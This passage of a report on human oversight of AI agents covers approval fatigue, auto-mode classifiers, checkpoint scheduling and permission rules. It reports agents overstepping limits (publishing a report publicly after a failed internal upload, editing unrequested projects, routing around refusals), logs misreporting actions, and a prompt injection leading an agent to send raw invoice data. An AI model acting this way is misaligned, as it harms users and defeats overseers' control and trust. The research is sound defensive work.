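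Turan defines reliability as the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action. For the review at position *ℓ* in the queue, it is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

The reviewer's capacity, *C*, is the number of reviews they can do before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls from 1 by 0.02 with each request, reaching 0.6 at the 45th and 0.2 at the 65th. It stays at 0.2 after that.

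For the simulation, Turan labelled 125 actions by coding agents by hand, rating 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. He counted the last two groups, 83 actions in all, as dangerous. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or the reviewer misses it. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
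|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A simplified calculation shows why escalating everything does worse than escalating only some actions. The calculation assumes that *C* = 25 and that dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue. With all 125 actions to review, the reviewer is perfect for the first 25, declines over the next 40, and stays at the minimum for the last 60, missing 52% of the dangerous ones on average. If the guard escalates only 64%, the reviewer sees 80 actions, 15 of them while at the minimum, and the average miss rate falls to about 36%. The guard now lets some dangerous actions through by itself, but the reviewer's improvement more than makes up for them. Turan's figures are somewhat higher, probably because more of the dangerous actions in his set came late in the queue.

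The same formula gives the effect of one extra prompt. Suppose the guard adds a request at position 45, where reliability is 0.6. Each of the next 20 reviews moves back one place and loses two percentage points of reliability. If half of those 20 actions are dangerous, the reviewer misses an average of 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 more dangerous actions. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at the new prompt is 0.6 times the chance that the action is dangerous, so the prompt is worth adding only if the action's chance of being dangerous is above one in three. In this model, a prompt about a routine edit does harm even when the reviewer answers it correctly.

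Turan presents this as a modelling result and credits earlier researchers with the idea of a reviewer who tires. The conclusion follows largely from the assumed formula, which he did not fit to data from people. Two-thirds of the actions in his set are dangerous, and many of those were chosen to be hard to classify, whereas dangerous commands are rare in ordinary coding. The 64% therefore doesn't indicate how often a real product should ask for approval.

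The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect matters more. Turan acknowledges that this is optimistic because even fresh reviewers make mistakes, and says his figures for danger let through are therefore too low. In Anthropic's study, the testers who met the command early refused it only 17% of the time, below the 20% Turan assigns to his most exhausted reviewer.

Putting the measured rates into the model almost removes the benefit of asking less often. Suppose reliability falls in a straight line from 17% at the first prompt to 5% at the fiftieth and then stays there, with dangerous actions again spread evenly. A reviewer who sees all 125 actions catches about 7.4% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who sees 80 catches about 8.8% of the dangerous actions among them, or about 7.9% of the total if the guard has already let a tenth of the dangerous actions through. The gain is half a percentage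 point, compared with Turan's 15. The estimate is rough because 17% is an average for early prompts and the testers had nothing at stake. But it suggests that cutting the number of prompts preserves careful attention only in reviewers who were attentive to begin with. More informative or better-timed prompts might help the others more.

The model also leaves out time. Reliability depends only on the number of earlier requests, so 100 prompts in an hour have the same effect as 100 in a month, and a night's sleep has no effect. In the model, holding requests until a breakpoint would not improve reliability either. Turan proposes measuring the curve in real reviewers. Such a study could also randomise the gaps between requests and what reviewers are doing when each one arrives.

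### Automatic review as the default

Anthropic responded by no longer asking people to approve most actions. It released auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. Auto mode became the default on some plans in August and on every plan with an update on 25 September, according to timwei (2026) in *Claude code 新手篇 8.5*. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on Pro, Max and Team plans.

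There are exceptions, according to Anthropic's guide. People who had already chosen another mode keep it, and organisations can switch auto mode off. Sessions in organisations with special settings for American health-privacy law start in Manual mode. Scripts that run the agent unattended also start in Manual mode, and there the harness refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up something to approve it.

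In auto mode, the agent can usually read files and edit those in the project without review, and the classifier checks most other actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. By contrast, a person reading a permission prompt often has the agent's explanation right above it.

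Some decisions still come back to the person, as Anthropic's documentation from September 2026 sets out:

- **Actions the user wants to see.** The user's own rules to ask first still produce a prompt, for example before the agent publishes code. Some outside tools also require a person's answer.
- **A single block.** The user can open a list of recent blocks and approve a retry by hand.
- **Repeated blocks.** When repeated blocks bring the prompts back, approving the action in question resumes auto mode.

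When no one is available to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of its work. The agent can also ask the user directly. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

Chance alone should rarely produce enough mistaken blocks to cause a pause. At the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's earlier evaluation, reaching the limit of 20 blocks in a session would take about 5,000 reviewed actions. Mistakes can cluster, though, because a classifier without the information that a company's server is safe may block every attempt to use it. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks this sort of information. A user who learns this from experience could come to treat the prompts that return after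 a pause as false alarms too, and approve an unsafe action.

Someone who carelessly approves a prompt to get back to work might also weaken the automatic review of later actions. In some of the classifier's misses, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier wrongly treated that as consent to the new one.

Auto mode makes prompts rarer, which should slow habituation. But Anthropic's study tested people answering a stream of ordinary prompts, and no comparable study has tested people who get a prompt after hours without one. They may look more carefully because the prompt is unusual, but they will also have had less reason to follow what the agent was doing. The detection rate was 17% early in a session, so we can't assume that reviewers who have seen few prompts will read the next one.

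## Where to place checks in a multi-step agent task

If a person will look at only a few of an agent's actions, someone has to choose which ones. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for the simplest case, a single action that the software could take, ask about or leave alone.

### A rule for one decision

Horvitz worked on LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email and estimated whether they would want to schedule a meeting. It could open the calendar with a draft appointment, ask first, or do nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, and *u* the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. Acting is better than doing nothing when

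*p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted) > *p* × *u*(do nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(do nothing, unwanted)

Asking has an expected value of the same form, and the software picks whichever option scores highest. The values below are invented for illustration.

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

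If the software couldn't ask the user, it should act whenever *p* is above 60%. If it can ask, it should do nothing when *p* is below about 17%, ask when *p* is between 17% and 89%, and act when *p* is above 89%. LookOut's users could set these two thresholds themselves, as a simple rule made in advance.

If interrupting a user who is concentrating lowers the utility of asking by another 0.1, whatever the answer, the range of confidence in which software should ask narrows to between 33% and 78%. Software that is 80% sure would now act without asking. LookOut was partly protected against this because its unwanted actions opened a window, which also distracted the user. Horvitz therefore raises the threshold for acting when the user is absorbed in something else. An agent that deletes a folder in the background doesn't distract the user, so it lacks this protection.

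Horvitz also considered when to ask. People spent longer on long emails before turning to the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering to help with them. If the user didn't answer, it withdrew the offer.

The rule works less well when an agent takes many steps. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right. Because 95% is above the 89% threshold, the rule lets the agent take every step without asking, yet the chance of completing all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A mistake at step 3 may also spoil later steps that build on it, and the amount of damage depends on when someone next checks the work. Including this damage in the value of an unwanted action is difficult, because that value would depend on where the later checks are, which is what the designer is trying to decide.

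### Confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for a way to decide where all the checks in a task should go at once. They first watched eight people use three existing agents for five jobs: booking a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of the first job they did and only the final result of the others.

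Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end. Checking everything was no better, and one participant would rather have done the work than check each step. When a result was wrong, people usually went through the same four stages:

- **Confirm:** compare the agent's result with what they expected.
- **Diagnose:** go back to the beginning and inspect the steps in order until they find the first wrong one.
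- **Correct:** tell the agent how to fix it.
- **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

The most common fault was a mismatch between what the agent logged and what it did. In one case, the log recorded that the agent had clicked 4 July as the start date of a hotel stay, but the screenshot showed 9 July. A reviewer who read only the log would have approved the wrong date.

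Some people did not follow the pattern. An experienced Overcooked player skipped obviously irrelevant steps, and people sometimes fixed a small mistake by hand instead of waiting for the agent. Other cases had no clear mistake to find, such as when the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport.

### The model

The model chooses checkpoints that minimise the expected time to finish the task correctly. It assumes that every result is either right or wrong, that the user has to inspect steps in order, and that one mistake makes all later steps wrong until the agent fixes it.

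The first assumption often fails in practice. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), several of the 12 people observed using a web-browsing agent changed what they wanted after seeing partial results.

In the general model, the agent's accuracy and all the times can vary from step to step. If they are the same throughout, the variables are:

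- *a*, the chance that the agent gets a step right
- *c*, the time the user takes to confirm a result at a checkpoint
- *d*, the time to inspect one step while looking for a mistake
- *x*, the time to explain the correction
- *r*, the time the agent takes to redo one step

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task, leaving out the agent's first run through the steps, is

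*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(none) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *x* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

Here *P*(none) is the chance of no mistake between the two checkpoints, which is *a*^(*j* − *i*). *P*(*m*) is the chance that the first mistake is at step *m*, which is *a*^(*m* − *i* − 1) × (1 − *a*). The sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*. *V* is the expected time left from a verified step if the remaining checkpoints are in the best places.

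For example, if the user last checked step 5 and the next checkpoint is after step 10, a first mistake at step 7 means inspecting steps 6 and 7 and redoing steps 7 through 10. The redone steps can go wrong again, so the formula restarts from step 6. A computer solves the formula backwards from the final step, which always has a check.

### Twenty steps with a 5% chance of error

In one simulation of image editing, Zhou and colleagues set *c* at 10 seconds, *d* at 3 and *r* at 10. The table applies those times to a 20-step task in which each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. The checkpoints are fixed, and each failed check is followed by a repair and another check. All three arrangements also need 200 seconds for the agent's first run, plus time to explain corrections, which is the same in each.

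| When the user checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 210.5 s | 3.2 s | 10.5 s | 224.2 s |
| After every five steps | 50.5 s | 8.9 s | 31.6 s | 91.0 s |
| Only at the end | 20.5 s | 24.7 s | 110.5 s | 155.7 s |

The agent makes about 1.05 mistakes that need correcting, wherever the checks are. With a check after every step, it repeats one step per mistake. With a check every five steps, it repeats three on average, and with a single check at the end, ten and a half. Checking every step avoids most of this repetition but takes three and a half minutes of confirmation. No other even spacing works better here than a check every five steps.

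When mistakes are rare and the task is long, the best gap between checks is roughly √(2*c* / (*e*(*d* + *r*))), where *e* is the chance of error per step. In this example, that is 5.5 steps. The gap grows when checks take longer and shrinks when mistakes become more common or take longer to repair.

The number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions, at least when all the steps are alike. Zhou and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations of each schedule with randomly placed checks, and their own schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one. Placement matters more when some steps are riskier. In a simulated task with four error-prone steps in the middle, the model put more of its checks there.

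The case for spacing out checks also depends on each check requiring some fixed effort, however many steps it covers. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that if the effort is proportional to the number of steps, it is best to check after every step. Reading five steps together then takes as much effort as reading them one at a time, so waiting saves none. For a human reviewer, much of the fixed effort comes from being interrupted.

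Zhou and colleagues leave out the time people take to resume interrupted work. If every check in the example also added the 8.6 seconds that Powers's students took to resume work after interruptions at fine breakpoints, the best even spacing would increase from five steps to about seven. It would stay at five for someone already waiting for the agent.

### More reliable agents need fewer checks, up to a point

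Zhou and colleagues varied the agent's per-step accuracy in a simulated 16-step task. At 70% accuracy or below, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. The number of checks fell quickly once accuracy passed 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained.

The 20-step example gives similar results. With a 1% error rate, checking every five steps adds 50 seconds, checking only at the end adds 39, and checking halfway and at the end adds 36. The best gap between checks is inversely proportional to the square root of the error rate, so an agent that makes a quarter of the errors can go about twice as far between checks.

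*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* finds a similar square-root rule for agents that must repeat every step since the last check, and equates it with J. W. Young's law for computer checkpoints. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, the predicted best gap between checks matched the measured one at all three prices the researchers set for a check. A program did the checking and made no mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues motivate their work with success rates of 30% to 60% for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which are now several generations old. Their schedules would probably have too many checks for current agents. But people still intervene often in many deployed systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

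Average accuracy isn't enough to decide how much review an agent needs. The same work cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

A bigger problem is that the model measures only time. It treats a deleted file or a payment to the wrong person as a few seconds of repeated work. As agents improve, it therefore removes checks for rare disasters as readily as for rare typing mistakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest accounting for money and risk as well as the time needed to redo a step, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

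### The trial with 48 people

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues built a simulated agent with fixed speed and planned mistakes, based on ones that real agents had made. Forty-eight people from a university supervised it in three domains:

| Domain | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
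| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Each participant did each kind of task twice, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. The two versions of a task had different content, such as office supplies in one and fitness equipment in the other, but the mistake was in the same position. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and of the two methods. Each participant also did one task without a mistake, so that they wouldn't always expect one.

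Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. People spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps.

Nearly all the benefit of intermediate checks came when the mistake was early. They cut the time taken by about 29% when the mistake was near the start and by about 2% when it was in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it was near the end. Checking the agent's plan therefore seems worthwhile, since misunderstanding the goal is the earliest mistake an agent can make. People often reject plans in Claude Code, which suggests that they do use such a check.

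Intermediate checks probably save less time in ordinary use than they did in the trial, because all the paired tasks contained a mistake. At the accuracy the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no mistake, and in those runs an intermediate check only adds time.

Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and seven preferred a single check at the end. Most also disagreed that the extra checks disrupted their flow. But they had nothing to do while the agent worked except watch a loading symbol, and someone interrupted while writing a report might feel differently.

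Zhou and colleagues report times, preferences, and most participants' opinion that intermediate checks reduced errors, but not the share of mistakes that people caught. They also assume in their model that a user who inspects a result always knows whether it is right and always finds the first wrong step.

### Reviewers who miss the mistake

That assumption looks far too generous. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to write six short Python functions with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a flaw that the supplied tests didn't detect, and the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the flaw in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. In the second round, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, they found and fixed it in 18 of 35.

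Participants were usually confident in the solution even when they missed the flaw, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those tasks. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on the tasks where they missed the flaw, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones where they found it.

When reviewers can miss mistakes, extra checkpoints give them more chances to catch early ones. Suppose each check has a 40% chance of catching an existing mistake, close to the 28 out of 71 in this study. In the 20-step example, a mistake from the first run would survive unnoticed 38% of the time with a check only at the end. With a check every five steps, this falls to 18%, because a mistake made at step 3 and missed at step 5 can still be caught at step 10, 15 or 20.

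The second figure assumes that each check gives the reviewer an independent chance to catch a flaw, which may be optimistic. If the reviewer misses a flaw because they always run the same superficial test, four checks are no better than one. More checks could also cause the approval fatigue that Turan modelled.

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) accounts for imperfect review when scheduling checks. Its model includes a number between 0 and 1 for how much error remains after a person reviews the work, and it weighs the burden of reviewing a longer draft against the uncertainty in the agent's output. When long drafts are a heavy burden, the reviews should come earlier. But users have to estimate how well they review, and the confidence ratings in Dissanayake and colleagues' study suggest that many would overestimate their ability.

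In that study, people caught 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the previous task had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a successful task came between the failure and the flawed task. The 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the difference holds up, a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and a checkpoint soon after a failure should work better than one after a run of successes.

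### Actions that look harmless without their history

Even an attentive reviewer sometimes fails because the request leaves out information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent reads a supplier's note containing hidden instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor.

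The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that sending this file breaks the user's instruction. A reviewer who is asked at a quiet moment can read the prompt more carefully, but the prompt doesn't show the invoice rows. To catch the problem, the reviewer needs to know what the file contains and remember the original restriction.

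Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of displaying such requests, with 20 volunteers for each. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. Some harmful requests were recognisable from the action itself, such as sending something to a forbidden recipient, while in others the harm depended on earlier steps.

| What the reviewer saw | Detection rate | False refusal rate | Median decision time |
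|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% (54 of 120) | 8.3% (10 of 120) | 16.3 s |
| The description and exact details of the action | 56.7% (68 of 120) | 10.0% (12 of 120) | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 67.5% (81 of 120) | 12.5% (15 of 120) | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% (91 of 120) | 14.2% (17 of 120) | 33.2 s |

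Reviewers became more willing to refuse as the displays became fuller, which explains only part of the improvement. They also got better at telling harmful requests from acceptable ones. Their sensitivity, *d′*, rose from about 1.26 with the short description to 1.60 with the log and 1.77 with the last display.

The last display quoted the user's restriction and stated the combined effect in a sentence or two, saying that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked to the events behind that statement and left the reviewer to decide whether this broke the restriction.

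Most of the gain came from giving reviewers more information. Detection rose by 11.7 percentage points when they saw the exact details of the action, and by another 10.8 when they also saw the user's instruction and the log. Rearranging the same facts added 8.3 points, but this gain is uncertain. After adjustment, the rearranged display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When harm passed through several intermediate files, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either display. One short statement may be too compressed to explain a long chain of causes.

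These reviewers had no other work, and half of what they saw was harmful. People who have already approved hundreds of harmless requests could catch a much smaller share of the harmful ones.

Software also has difficulty detecting some violations without the history of earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files came from which sources. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but 16 when they removed its record of the accumulated history.

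The reviewers in the experiment saw only correct statements of consequences, but a real monitor would sometimes miss a consequence or describe it incorrectly. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but mistaken summary could mislead people, and propose testing whether reviewers notice such mistakes.

A tidier history can also give people false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 people tasks the web-browsing agent had completed and asked whether its answers were right. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when a flowchart summarised the agent's steps, and 65% when a list showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different questions, so the comparison is only rough. Several people accepted a wrong answer because the steps seemed reasonable.

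In a follow-up with 12 other people, the researchers added the list to the agent's full record. Accuracy was 77% with both and 73% with the record alone, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it.

Showing the history also affects how often an agent should ask. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers took about twice as long with the display built around consequences as with the short description. Under the square-root formula, doubling the confirmation time puts checks about 40% further apart. A harness with a fixed amount of the reviewer's time would then ask less often and show more each time. This works only if no harmful step takes effect before the next check.

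## Permission rules set before the work starts

Even a well-placed checkpoint requires someone to decide while an agent waits. With a rule written before the task starts, the person can decide earlier, when they have no interrupted work to get back to. The rule also applies to the hundredth request exactly as it did to the first. But the person has to decide before knowing the circumstances.

### Allow, ask and never

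Permission rules, like those in Claude Code, can allow a type of action, block it, or make the agent ask first. Only rules that allow or block an action let the person decide at a calm moment, before the work starts. A rule that makes the agent ask postpones the decision until the agent reaches the action, whatever the person is doing then.

Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a lot of time on permission rules, and one kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others left the default settings alone. Those who set their own limits based them on failures they had already met or could imagine, so the limits could easily miss an unfamiliar kind of failure.

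*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why agents make this problem worse. A phone app can request its permissions at installation if its developers know what data it will use. An agent picks its tools and data as it works, so neither its developers nor its user can list them beforehand.

A poor guess matters less if the user can correct it later. But in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) found that only six of 21 proposed permission systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission. They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but old ones still had it when the user reopened them.

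A rule also needs software that can enforce it. Many developers write their rules in CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-language instructions that Claude Code reads. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, searched 481 of these files, all public, for security rules. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules found had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. Claude Code can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" because the rule names a command. It has no built-in control for "Never commit secrets or tokens" because none of its controls reads what the agent is committing. The model may well follow the second rule, but the developer gets no warning that nothing else enforces it.

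### A simulated day with 18 actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) tested whether setting rules in advance protects people better than answering requests one by one. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, a trip to the airport and evening planning.

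Everyone saw the same 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond anything the user had requested. Yan compared three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval (34 people):** the participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automated review (44 people):** an AI model had judged each action before the study. It let eight go ahead and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
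- **Standing rules (35 people):** the participant first chose allow, ask or never for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
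| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Overreach approved when a prompt showed it | 40.3% (96 of 238) | 46.1% (142 of 308) | 66.8% (133 of 199) |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups.

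Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, which could have biased the comparison. But the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was even larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people assigned at random. Only 16 of them had standing rules, so that estimate is less precise.

The rules saved little time. Participants spent about half a minute setting them, which used up most of the time they saved on prompts. The remaining saving of 13 seconds could be due to chance. Yan expects the net saving to grow with longer use, since people set the rules only once.

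### Why the rules settled so little

The 35 participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of them chose "ask" for all four categories. On average, participants saw 7.1 fewer prompts than the per-action group, but five of those were for actions outside every category, so their rules removed only about two.

The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. The agent therefore carried out 148 overreach actions, 133 of them with a participant's explicit approval.

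If these participants had refused prompts as often as the per-action group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group blocked. The protection failed mainly because participants refused too few of the prompts.

People avoided firmer rules partly because the categories were broad. "Spend money" covered both the ride to the airport that the user had requested and a $25 lounge pass that the user had not asked for. An allow rule would have let the agent pay for both, and a never rule would have blocked both. Before the task, participants had said how an agent should handle two examples from each category. Their two answers differed in 66 of the 140 cases, and they chose an ask rule in 53 of those.

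Breadth can't be the whole explanation. None of the required actions involved private information, so a "never" rule for it would not have blocked any of them, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Yan points out that they were making a general rule without knowing which cases it would cover. Given that uncertainty, keeping the option open was reasonable.

### More approvals from fewer prompts

The standing-rules group had the highest approval rate for every one of the seven overreach actions.

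| Overreach action | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
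| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

Yan does not attribute these rates to standing rules, because participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. Someone who felt strongly about private messages could have chosen "never" and seen no prompt about them, which would leave more permissive people answering. In the other two groups, everyone answered all seven prompts.

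This selection can't explain the whole gap, though. Across everyone in both groups, 60.4% of overreach still went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval, if automatic blocks count as refusals and automatic executions as approvals. Because the groups differed in several ways at once, this comparison can't show which part of the standing-rules arrangement was responsible.

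"Overreach" here means any action outside the assigned task, even a welcome one. Nearly everyone was happy for the agent to call the airport. Without that action, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains. Participants also approved 24 of the 56 overreach prompts for which they had answered "never" to a matching example minutes earlier. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or been careless. Yan did not collect their reasons.

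Choosing "ask" may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, so the prompt seemed like proof that the safeguard was working. The experiment didn't test this explanation. It did find that people in all three groups felt about equally in control, so those with standing rules had little reason to suspect they were less well protected.

Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer suggests that people would review more carefully if they saw fewer prompts. The fairest test of that in Yan's data compares per-action approval with automated review, because Yan randomly assigned everyone in those two groups and both groups saw all seven overreach actions. Automated review cut the prompts from 18 to 10, and participants read in the instructions that the agent would ask when it was unsure. People still approved 46.1% of the overreach actions with automated review, compared with 40.3% with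 per-action approval, a difference small enough to be chance.

The test is weak because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's study of coding sessions, the refusal rate was lowest after 50 or more prompts. Yan's results therefore don't rule out approval fatigue in long sessions, but they suggest that people won't start refusing bad requests just because they get fewer prompts.

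### Writing the rule when the first request arrives

A person could instead make a lasting rule when the first request of its kind appears. They would have a real case to consider, but they would be deciding in the middle of other work. The "always allow" button already works this way, though often too broadly. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to search a sales folder for prices. If the user chooses "always allow" for the search tool, the agent can later search the user's whole home directory without asking.

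Li and colleagues built ConLeash, a system that offers narrower permissions, such as always allowing searches within the sales folder. It prompts the user again when the agent goes beyond that limit. They tested it by replaying 50 real sessions in which agents had crossed such a limit 291 times. ConLeash detected 278 of the crossings, while an "always allow" rule for each tool detected none.

Sixteen people then used both ConLeash and ordinary prompts. Thirteen had said beforehand that they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. During the study, people granted lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. These figures don't measure whether people chose well, but a hasty choice does less damage when the rule is narrow.

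Wu and colleagues also found that people will make lasting decisions when the request is specific. They analysed the answers of 203 people who were training an imaginary assistant to share their data. On average, participants chose "always share" for 33.8% of requests and "never share" for 10.7%, so they made a lasting decision on 44.5% of requests. Yan's participants did so for only 18.6% of their rules. The studies differ too much for a close comparison, but people probably find it easier to decide about a specific piece of data for a specific purpose than about a whole category.

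However, a standing permission can repeat a mistake. When participants wrongly thought the assistant needed the data it requested, they shared it 78% of the time. In 30% of cases they chose "always", which would let the assistant get the data again without another prompt.

### What practitioners mean by repeated approval

An agent could also learn rules from a person's past answers. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to one recipient, the software might propose an allow rule for that recipient and let the user confirm it. Salerno and colleagues' warning that repeated approval may reflect fatigue applies here too. They based their survey questions on interviews with software practitioners held between June and August 2026, and 107 of the 115 respondents answered the questions about permissions.

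About a third of those 107 said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth approved requests by default. Asking users to confirm the proposed rule would help only if they read that prompt more carefully than other approval requests.

Practitioners were also divided about blanket permission. In the survey, 22.4% of respondents refused to give it and preferred a prompt each time. Some interviewees gave it but excluded certain commands, credentials or sensitive code.

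The survey did not separate lasting permission from a single approval, but its answers suggest where people might accept an allow rule. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, and about four in five were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment or the access had clear limits. The strongest candidates for never rules were access to sensitive data, which 61.7% would never grant, and full administrator rights (56.1%). Only 23.4% ruled out deletion, though 69.2% said they were less likely to allow it. Deleting a file matters little if there is a backup, and a rule written in advance may not be able to take that into account.

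Clear limits don't always keep an agent to its task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

A refusal can also be too narrow. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to let people rule out an entire approach as well as a single action. For example, someone could forbid anything that requires their password, not just reading one password file. Such a rule would be harder to enforce because the software would have to recognise every action the rule covers.

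## Several agents asking one person

In most of the experiments on review, each person dealt with one agent. Someone who runs five agents gets requests from all of them, and some requests may wait while the person answers another. So the time at which a reviewer sees a request depends on the other agents' requests as well as the reviewer's own work.

### How many agents people run

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, counted how many Codex agents people ran at once during a week in June 2026. They treated agents as simultaneous if the agents worked in separate conversations for at least 30 seconds of overlapping time. About two-thirds of users outside OpenAI never ran two at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI staff, 10.7% never ran more than one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point.

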